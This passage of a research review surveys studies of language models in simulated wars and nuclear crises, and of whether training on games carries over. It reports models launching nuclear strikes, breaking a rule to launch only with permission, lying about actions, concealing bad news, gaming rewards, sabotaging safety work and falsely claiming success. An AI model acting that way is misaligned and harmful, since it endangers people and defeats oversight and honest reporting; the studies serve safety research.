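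| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

All but one of the 42 sides reached 125, so both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games. The 95% figure is therefore correct for signalling.

The table implies that at least one side reached the level of nuclear use (450 or higher) in between 76% and 95% of games. In total, 32 sides did so. With two sides per game, that means at least 16 games, or 76%. The maximum is 20 games, or 95%, because GPT-5.2 never went above 125 against itself.

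A side that reached 450 or higher did not necessarily use a nuclear weapon. The options at 850 and 950 are threats, so a side that jumped straight to threatening cities would count as having crossed the threshold for tactical use. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If that count is complete, nuclear weapons were used in most games, at least 13 of the 21. The share could be as high as 95% according to the table, but that figure is certain only for signalling.

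### Single answers instead of games

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published a benchmark that has no opponent and no turns. Two experts in international relations wrote its 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and 25 each about arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping others from building them. In each one, the model recommends an action to a named country. The escalation scenarios have five possible answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force.

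The researchers varied the country and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models from American and Chinese developers, with the answer choices in random order, and collected 380,560 responses.

Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) but also nuclear use (1.9%), so an average level of aggression would describe it poorly.

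The adviser's country made a large difference. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear threats and use was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences are not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies that a good adviser would take into account. In a smaller check, a quarter of the responses on China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

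Extra pressure had less effect. In one version, the researchers added that the situation threatened the country's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. Deadlines seemed to have a much larger effect in Payne's games, but there models could be trying to escape a losing position, which the benchmark doesn't include.

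The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. An officer who asked such a question once would not know that asking again might produce a very different answer. Gemini, the most consistent model, was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

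A model's behaviour in a crisis was also a poor guide to its answers on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least aggressive models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, all eight models recommended against it at least 99% of the time.

Nuclear use appeared in under 2% of answers in one study but in most of Payne's games, partly because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Payne's appendix lists 28 actions at 450 or higher before the final turns, which could add at most 42. The total is therefore between 4% and 11% of the tournament's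 roughly 658 actions, and it includes some that were only threats.

The rate per decision was therefore higher in the games than in the benchmark, but by much less than the headlines suggest. That rate matters to an officer who asks a model for one recommendation, while a government that let a model advise it throughout a long crisis would need to know how often the advice over a whole crisis included a nuclear strike.

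### Strikes on civilians

Harm to civilians can rise without nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, an October 2025 study by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, adapted Rivera's design to measure this harm. Each simulation had six countries, all run by the same model, in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

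On every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets such as airbases, five on dual-use targets such as power stations and ports, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, unlike those on civilian targets.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
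| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

All three models chose civilian targets, but they mostly avoided them. In each simulation, six countries each chose three actions per turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices in total. Random choices would produce about 42 civilian strikes, while Llama 3.1 averaged fewer than four. This is only partly reassuring, because a commander would expect an adviser never to propose bombing a refugee camp. The number of civilian strikes varied little by region, and the models differed much less on dual-use targets than on civilian ones.

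Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three real attacks on similar targets. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The models chose deadlier targets as the conflict went on, with the average rising from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test of single answers could not have revealed this change. The numbers are useful for comparing models and stages of a conflict, but they are too rough to predict deaths in a real war because they ignore factors such as warnings and the time of day.

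As in Payne's study, the design may have encouraged aggression, because half the available actions were strikes. Drinkall acknowledges both this and the lack of human players to compare with the models.

### The studies compared

| Study | Models | Size | What it measured | Main result | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues (2024) | 5 | 8 countries, 3 starting scenarios | Escalation over time | Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly | None |
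| Lamparth and colleagues (2024, later version) | Several | 1 US–China crisis, no nuclear options | Differences from experts' choices | Models could be more aggressive | 214 experts |
| *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) | 3 | 90 simulations of 14 turns | Strikes on civilian and dual-use targets | All models chose some civilian targets | None |
| Payne (2026) | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | Level of escalation, signals and wins | Nuclear use in most games, no concessions | None |
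| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | 8 | 380,560 answers | Nuclear recommendations and consistency | Threats in 8–22% of escalation answers, use in under 2% | None |

The only language-model study with human players gave them no nuclear options, so the claim that language models are readier than people to use nuclear weapons rests on comparing different games. The claim is plausible, given how reluctant Pauly's players were and how often Payne's models crossed the nuclear threshold, but nobody has tested it directly. Jensen and colleagues suggest collecting experts' answers to their scenarios, which would be a fairly inexpensive way to start. They warn that experts may disagree sharply, so a useful baseline would need many experts.

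None of the five studies tested a model advising a real commander. In four, the models' choices took effect in the simulation without anyone reviewing them, and in the fifth, a benchmark, nobody received the recommendations. The studies estimate how often models recommend threats, but not how often commanders would follow them, which affects how many threats a model would add. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises in which its commander would not otherwise have made one. The model adds threats in 2% of crises if commanders follow one such recommendation in ten, and in 10% if they follow half.

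The nearest attempt is an undergraduate thesis, which its author summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. Survey participants faced a situation like Petrov's with support from an AI system, and the author presents the results as evidence of automation bias. But answering a survey is very different from commanding nuclear forces. West Point cadets also resisted wrong AI advice better than the public did, which suggests that trained officers might respond differently.

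A better test would give the same crisis to many teams of officers and randomly choose which teams receive a model's advice. Some of that advice would have to recommend a nuclear threat, so that researchers could see whether the officers questioned it. The test would also need to use the system that officers would have in service, because Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the versions they tested.

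## Why language models escalate and what reduces it

Researchers have proposed several reasons why language models escalate in simulated crises. Their training text may favour threats over compromise. A game's objective may rule out a settlement, or its list of moves and its deadline may push players towards force. A model trained to be helpful may put its task above avoiding harm.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Developers have to change the models if escalation comes from the training text, but if it comes from the objective the model is given, an officer may get calmer advice by rewriting one sentence. The causes can coexist, and the experiments so far suggest that several of them matter.

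### What the models have read

Panda and Reddie blame escalation on the text that models are trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy, by authors such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer authors have written about how to calm an intense conventional war before it turns nuclear, or how to end a nuclear war after limited use. Official statements add to the imbalance because deterrence works only if the enemy believes the threat, so governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials mostly voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

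Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on Rivera's experiment, also suspects that the training text leads models to escalate, The Decoder reports. But she told Politico, "We don't really know why that is."

Models sometimes repeat what is in their training data. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. There is no nuclear war between states for a model to repeat, but its training data includes many accounts of how one might begin.

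The training text can't be the whole explanation for escalation, because a model's behaviour changes while its training text stays the same. GPT-5.2 was cautious in most of Payne's open-ended games but aggressive in the games with a deadline. The text may make a model more likely to escalate, but something in the situation must still trigger it.

Panda and Reddie find it reasonable to suspect, as Payne does, that developers' later training of models on human ratings encourages escalation. Rivera's results suggest the opposite. According to Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models and was the only one without that training.

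Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about de-escalation, and about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. They don't estimate how much new writing it would take to change a model's behavior.

### A side with orders to settle the dispute

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate and were surprised when they didn't. Their game put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a military crisis over an old border dispute. They tried three set-ups:

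- Each side set its own agenda. The two sides avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations.
- Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. Both sides again found ways out, this time without demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This time the models used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than from the models' dispositions. This is plausible because a player ordered to resolve a dispute on its own terms fails if it accepts a compromise, even if it might have settled for a quiet border when free to set its own goals.

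The evidence is very thin, as the researchers acknowledge, because they ran each set-up only a few times. A model that uses nuclear weapons in half of all games would still have a one-in-eight chance of not using them in any of three games.

League and Dawson's game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's players had assigned goals and chose moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's players at first had no assigned goals and described their moves freely. Either difference could explain why League and Dawson's first two set-ups stayed peaceful, but they could not tell which one mattered.

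### The menu and the deadline

A menu of moves can cause escalation if it leaves out a peaceful move that a model would have chosen. Payne's game offered eight concessions and no model took any of them, so a lack of peaceful options does not explain the escalation there. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. He did not test either idea.

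Jensen and colleagues tested their answer choices by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions and asking the models for their own proposals. The models rejected the listed answers in 12 of 64 responses about escalation, 28 of 72 about other nuclear questions and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 of those arms control responses, they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

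Two experts then compared the 40 proposals with the answers the same model usually gave without the new option. At least one expert matched 28 of them to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The menu therefore seems to distort single answers only modestly. It might matter more in a long game, where each distorted move changes the situation both players face next.

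The effect of deadlines is harder to isolate, because Payne's games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, held the story nearly constant. Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a nuclear launch wins immediately because Beta cannot retaliate. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds and asked a model to advise Alpha in the tenth and last.

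The scripts left Alpha losing (with 10% of the resource to Beta's 55%), tied (30% each) or winning (55% to 10%). With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when losing and never when tied or winning. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when Alpha was about to win. All the versions had a final round, so the experiment cannot show what either model would have done without one.

### When the task outweighs the harm

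Developers commonly try to make models helpful, harmless and honest. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that catastrophic decisions happen when the aim of being helpful overwhelms the other two. They ran 4,800 simulations with 12 models to see how often an agent would take a catastrophic action, and 9,600 more to see whether the agent would then lie about it.

In half of the scenarios, the agent led a country at war and had to either dominate other nations or resist an invasion. The other half took place in a biology laboratory. The agent had up to 30 rounds and a short list of actions, one of which was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. A second model described the results of each action, and Xu and colleagues set it to report a bad outcome 75% of the time. The agent could ask a supervisor for permission to take the catastrophic action, but the supervisor always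 refused.

Most of the models took the catastrophic action, at rates from 13% to 99%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did in the war scenarios. Nearly all the models launched more often when resisting an invasion than when seeking dominance. Claude Opus was similarly ready to launch when it was losing.

Xu and colleagues then varied the scenarios, using GPT-4o as the agent. It took the catastrophic action more often when the action was more likely to work and when its other efforts kept failing, and less often when the action would do more harm. These results fit their explanation, but another does not fit well. The importance of the task made no clear difference, although an agent that weighs its task against harm should risk more harm for a country's survival than for a minor repair.

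Two changes made the agent safer. One was an option to abort the task, which greatly reduced catastrophic actions but didn't eliminate them. Some of the harm therefore came from giving the agent no way to stop. The other was an instruction not to take the catastrophic action without permission. Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each scenario with this rule and found the most violations in the invasion scenario, where the agent broke the rule 10 times when the supervisor gave no clear answer and 8 times when the supervisor refused.

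A failure rate of about 1% would be low for a chatbot but is far too high for a system that controls nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues conclude that instructions in ordinary language cannot guarantee safety. Software that blocks the launch command until a person enters a code would not depend on the model following instructions. This works for a model that can act, but it doesn't prevent a model that only advises people from giving bad advice.

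### Settings and instructions that lowered escalation

Elbaum and Panter looked for remedies that an officer without technical training could use. They ran each version of Rivera's game ten times, over 14 simulated days, with the small model Mistral-7B playing every country. Each action received an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
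|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A summary of research on escalation, in about 50 words | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to write down a strategy that balances goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to write down strategies for de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and a lower temperature makes the most likely words even more likely. To simplify, suppose a model chose whole actions this way, with a 60% chance of negotiating, 30% of imposing a blockade and 10% of launching a strike. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always negotiates.

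Lowering the temperature removes rare, extreme choices. But if a strike were the model's most likely choice, a low temperature would make it strike almost every time. Low temperature also doesn't make different models agree. Elbaum and Panter note that Jensen and colleagues found large differences between models in an earlier benchmark, even at a temperature of zero.

The instruction about de-escalation worked best. It reduced the total number of nuclear actions across ten simulations from about six to none. But the countries still escalated as the days passed. On the last day, the average escalation score was 11.1 without any changes, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction.

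Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. In their game, escalation was easier to reduce than critics had feared. They chose Mistral as a hard test because it is small and has had little safety training, but other models might respond differently. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so an adviser that always recommended backing down would score very well even if its country lost every dispute.

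### The same crisis in Japanese

If a few extra words can make a model more cautious, other changes to a prompt might make it less so. Touchent changed only the language, giving nine models the same crisis in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs of each version. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected the model "to WIN" and did not mention civilians or morality. These are the launch rates in English and Japanese:

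| Model | Losing: English | Losing: Japanese | Tied: English | Tied: Japanese | Winning: English | Winning: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 97% | 88% | 97% | 79% | 85% |
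| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 93% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 93% | 83% | 93% | 100% | 87% |

Japanese made the three Claude models and Gemini Pro more cautious in at least one position. The other five models launched in most runs in every language. French and Portuguese had mixed effects. When Alpha was winning, French cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to zero, but both languages raised Gemini Pro's from 53% to 100%.

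Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language in which Claude Sonnet had to reason separately, using the version in which Alpha was winning. The reasoning language mattered more. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%.

Sonnet had launched in 40% of the English runs when it was given no instruction about reasoning. Telling it to think and write its analysis in English more than doubled that rate. Elbaum and Panter's instructions also made a model write down its thoughts, but directed them towards risk. Asking a model to think harder is therefore not enough to prevent escalation, because the effect depends on what the model thinks about.

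Sonnet's explanations suggest how the languages differed. In Japanese, it often wrote about moral duty and millions of lives. In the English runs where Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 where its explanation contained moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. This doesn't prove that the moral words caused the restraint, because the model produced the explanation and the decision together.

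Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims, and that reasoning in Japanese draws on those associations. This supports Panda and Reddie's view that the text matters, but other explanations are possible. Claude translated the prompts, so the versions may differ in tone, and safety training may vary between languages. Prompting Sonnet in French, which has no comparable history, also stopped it from launching when Alpha was winning.

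The table also indicates that escalation depends partly on the model, not only on the game. All nine models had the same objective, menu and final round, but in the tied position in English, Claude Opus never launched, while GPT-5.2 and three others always did.

### Advice that depends on the wording

An adviser should change its recommendation when the facts change, such as when an officer adds that the enemy has begun to fuel its missiles. But if the recommendation also changes when only the wording does, the commander cannot tell whether the advice reflects the crisis or how someone phrased the question.

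This problem also occurs without menus. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) examined military advice that models wrote in their own words. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, rewording a prompt or just running it again changed what the models recommended.

Allied staffs might ask the same model for advice in different languages. If an American officer asked in English, a Japanese officer asked in Japanese, and the model behaved as Claude Sonnet did in the tied position, they would receive opposite advice on launching about 78% of the time. Two officers who both asked in English would receive opposite advice about 13% of the time. These rates come from an invented game with no retaliation, and real advice would not follow them, but the officers could easily mistake such a disagreement for a difference in intelligence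 or judgement.

Officers may also steer a model without meaning to. An officer who already favours a strike may write in the prompt that the country's survival is at stake, and some models then recommend nuclear options more often. The recommendation looks to the commander like an independent second opinion, but it partly repeats the officer's view.

Armed forces can reduce these risks by writing standard prompts and testing them before a crisis. They could also have the software ask each question in several equivalent ways and show how far the answers agree. If the model recommends a blockade for 6 of 10 wordings and a strike for the other 4, the commander should see that split. Lowering the temperature would not have the same effect, because it makes a model repeat its answer to one wording, which can hide that another wording would produce a different answer.

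### What games between models can measure

Panda and Reddie's objection that games between models are not evidence about people also applies to these experiments. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that in studies like Payne's a model makes the decision, and that governments have good reasons not to allow this, such as the risk that an enemy might manipulate the model's inputs.

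League and Dawson accept Panda and Reddie's point but argue that models are still worth studying, because teams of people and AI systems may make future decisions. An army could then gain from knowing what its own model and its enemy's tend to recommend. This argument is convincing as long as researchers treat the games as tests of an adviser.

Results from models and people sometimes agree. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* found that escalation in AI simulations often stayed limited and that stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining were the most common outcomes. Tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led to similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most plausible. This agreement is encouraging, but models are trained on the same strategic literature that experts read, so the two are not independent.

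Models may also behave differently because they are in a game. Touchent presented the launch as a move in an academic board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. High launch rates in such games may therefore overstate how often the same models would recommend a real strike.

### How to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose starting with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Over a few hundred runs, they would vary whether players set their own goals and whether they choose from a menu. Adding the deadline as a third factor gives eight combinations. With 50 runs of each, researchers could compare 200 games that have a given feature with 200 that don't, and measure that feature's average effect to within about 10 percentage points.

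Researchers have to vary each feature separately. To isolate the effect of the deadline, they could stop every game after 15 turns but tell only half of the players in advance. To isolate the effect of the menu, they could have people score the freely written moves on the same scale as the listed ones, without knowing which version each move came from. The starting position and the rest of the story would stay the same throughout.

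Testing all the combinations matters because one feature may only have an effect together with another. Suppose the experiment produced these rates of nuclear use:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | 5% | 5% |
| Players have orders to win | 20% | 60% |

The deadline raises nuclear use by 20 percentage points on average, but the effect depends on the players' instructions. It adds 40 points for players with orders to win and has no effect on those with their own goals. An army that saw only the average might ban deadlines from its prompts, when rewriting the objective would work better.

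The remaining explanations need further tests. Researchers could test whether a helpful agent escalates because it cannot abandon its task by letting half of the players hand the decision back to a person. They could test the role of training text by training one copy of an open model on accounts of crises that ended peacefully and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then having both play the same games.

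Researchers would then have to repeat the games with other models and with human players, because more runs of a single model would not reveal a bias that affects every run. League and Dawson compare rerunning one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

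## Whether strategies learned in games carry over to other behaviour

Behaviour carries over when an AI learns it in one training setting and then shows it in others. The concern about training AI on war games depends on this happening.

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on a wargame and then measured its behaviour in other settings. The models in the crisis simulations had no such training, and CICERO's deceptions took place inside Diplomacy. The available evidence is therefore indirect and comes from other games, training on harmful tasks and training on good behaviour.

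A direct test would train one copy of a model to win a wargame and give a second copy the same amount of training on something else. Researchers would need the second copy because any extra training can change a model. They would then compare the two copies on ordinary work. If the second copy gave dishonest answers 5% of the time, they would need roughly 1,000 answers from each copy for a good chance of detecting a rate of 8% in the wargame-trained copy.

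### Games of hidden roles

The closest study to this test is *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* by He, Li and colleagues (2026), who trained language models on three games in which some players hide their role. In Werewolves, for example, two players secretly choose a victim each night. By day, they pretend to be villagers while everyone argues about whom to execute.

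The models began by imitating winning turns from stronger models. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for winning, without rewarding or punishing lies. The win rate of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and to 81% after 180 rounds of reinforcement learning.

He and colleagues then gave this model 290 conversations in which it had a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zip.

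| Answers | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 rounds | After 240 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie (concealing or equivocating) | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Outright falsehood | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning changed how the model misled people more than how often. Outright falsehoods fell by about 16 percentage points between imitation training and round 240, but partial lies replaced them, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

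The model's play had shifted in a similar way. When it had a hidden role, it told known falsehoods in 7% of its speeches, down from 13%, but its rate of accusing players it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. The other players could not disprove such an accusation from the game's record. CICERO also relied more on concealment than on false statements. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that it often stopped messaging players it was about to betray.

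An officer might not welcome this change, because she can send a drone to check a false claim that a bridge is intact but may not notice when a report leaves the bridge out.

The experiment is still weak evidence about war games. The honesty test covered one training run of one small model, and another AI both played the human and judged the answers. The experiment also had no control model given the same reinforcement learning on a task without deception, so the games may not have caused the shift.

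The model's skill at the games carried over less reliably. In three hidden-role games it had not trained on, its win rate rose from 40% to 54% after 180 rounds, then fell to 45% after 240, while it kept improving at the games it practised. When it played the hidden side against an unfamiliar opponent, it won 37.5% of games both before and after reinforcement learning. Its deception had adapted to the opponent it trained against. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) also reports better concealment after Werewolf training. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%, but those figures cover only play inside the game.

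### Narrow misconduct that spreads

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) is an early attempt to measure how agents in text adventure games trade off ethical behaviour against reward. It scores behaviour inside the games, so it cannot show whether that behaviour carries over to other settings.

Better evidence came in 2025, when Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code, a narrow kind of misconduct, could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

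In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect. They trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its scores on two medical tests fell by 35 and 30 points out of 100, and its scores on three tests of general conduct fell by about as much (36, 46 and 27 points).

Anthropic's November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is closer to game training because the misconduct arose through reinforcement learning. The researchers taught a model facts about reward hacking (also called specification gaming), then trained it on tasks whose scoring it could exploit. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model learned to cheat and at about the same time began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work. The timing suggests that the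 cheating and other misconduct had a common cause. Other researchers would struggle to repeat the study because the model is proprietary and Anthropic published limited details of the training.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes "vulnerability games", which are experimental tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, a model answered questions and reported whether its own answers were correct. When audits were rare, it learned to claim success whether or not it had answered correctly. In an invented example, a false claim of success earns 1 point if nobody checks it and loses 5 if somebody does. Lying then earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points per answer if 10% of answers are audited, but loses an average of 0.2 if 20% are.

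According to IBM Research, models that had learned one exploit often cheated on new tasks too, or found new exploits faster. A "student" model trained on a cheating model's outputs also cheated more. The account gives no figures for the size of these effects.

The models in these studies had learned conduct that most people would call harmful or dishonest. The results therefore apply less to a wargame agent that wins by ambushing an enemy column, since that is how the game is meant to be played. They apply more to an agent that exploits an error in the simulator, like the one that drove armoured vehicles across impassable terrain, or one that learns to report a success it did not achieve. If the agent is a general-purpose language model, errors in the simulator may therefore matter more than the violence it simulates.

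### Competing for an audience

Competition can also reward dishonesty even when there is no loophole to exploit. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people judged pairs of messages, and training favoured the winner. In the version shown here, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model then checked messages about new products, candidates and news stories for harmful content.

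| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harm on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

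The models' behaviour got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The most striking figure in the paper's abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

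El and Zou tested the models on the same kinds of task they had trained on, so they did not measure whether the behaviour carries over to other tasks. Their result matters most for a planning assistant that is rewarded in training when officers choose its plan. If officers choose optimistic plans more often, the assistant could learn to understate casualties, even if its simulator calculates battles perfectly. An army could avoid this incentive by rewarding the plan's simulated results instead, but the simulator's errors would then affect what the assistant learns.

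### Self-play that helped

Training on zero-sum games can teach a model useful skills that carry over to other tasks. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, then tested them on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The average score of the base version of Qwen3-4B, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%.

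Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model helped less, raising the average to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found examples of reasoning methods that seemed to carry over from games to mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values. For example, a poker player can work out what a bet earns on average by considering what happens if the opponent folds and if the opponent calls, and the same method solves probability problems.

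The gain was only 2 percentage points for a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final result tends to teach tricks specific to a game, and proposes giving extra weight to reasoning that could be useful elsewhere. More importantly for concerns about war games, SPIRAL measured ability, not conduct. The same training might make a model better at mathematics and more willing to deceive, and these tests would detect only the improvement in mathematics.

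Another self-play experiment did measure conduct. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model played both an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker received a harmful or harmless request and rewrote it. It disguised harmful requests as innocent ones and made harmless requests look suspicious.
2. The defender replied without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
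3. Another model judged the reply. The attacker gained when the defender produced harmful material or refused a harmless request, and the defender gained when it avoided both.

The attacker was rewarded when the defender refused needlessly, so the defender could not win by refusing everything. Across five models, the training cut successful attacks by up to 95% on models that already had safety training.

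A mathematical argument supports the method. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose the defender scores zero for a refusal and less than zero for a harmful answer. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. The players would not be at an equilibrium, so every answer at an equilibrium must be safe. This guarantee covers only harm that the judging model detects, and real training may not reach an equilibrium.

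The model spent half the game writing deceptive prompts, yet it became safer in tests. Practising attacks therefore does not necessarily make a model harmful in general, at least when it also practises defence. But the designers had defined winning as giving safe and useful answers, and a wargame won by destroying the enemy offers no comparable reward for safety.

### Rewards for keeping faith

Designers can also reward a model for treating the other player well. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray. Suppose that each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The best choice depends on what training counts as reward:

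| What the agent is rewarded for | Partner cooperates: cooperate or betray | Partner betrays: cooperate or betray | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own points | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | Always betray |
| Both players' points added together | 6 or 5 | 5 or 2 | Always cooperate |
| Its own points, minus 3 for betraying a cooperative partner | 3 or 2 | 0 or 1 | Copy the partner |

In 2024 Tennant and colleagues trained a language model with moral rewards, some based on total welfare and others on duty. According to *MoralReason* (2025), the model also applied what it had learned in similar games, but the test situations were too much like the training to prove that the learning generalised. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used a version of the same game to create training examples for two agents, one selfish and one morally motivated, so a game's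 rules do not determine which values a model learns from it.

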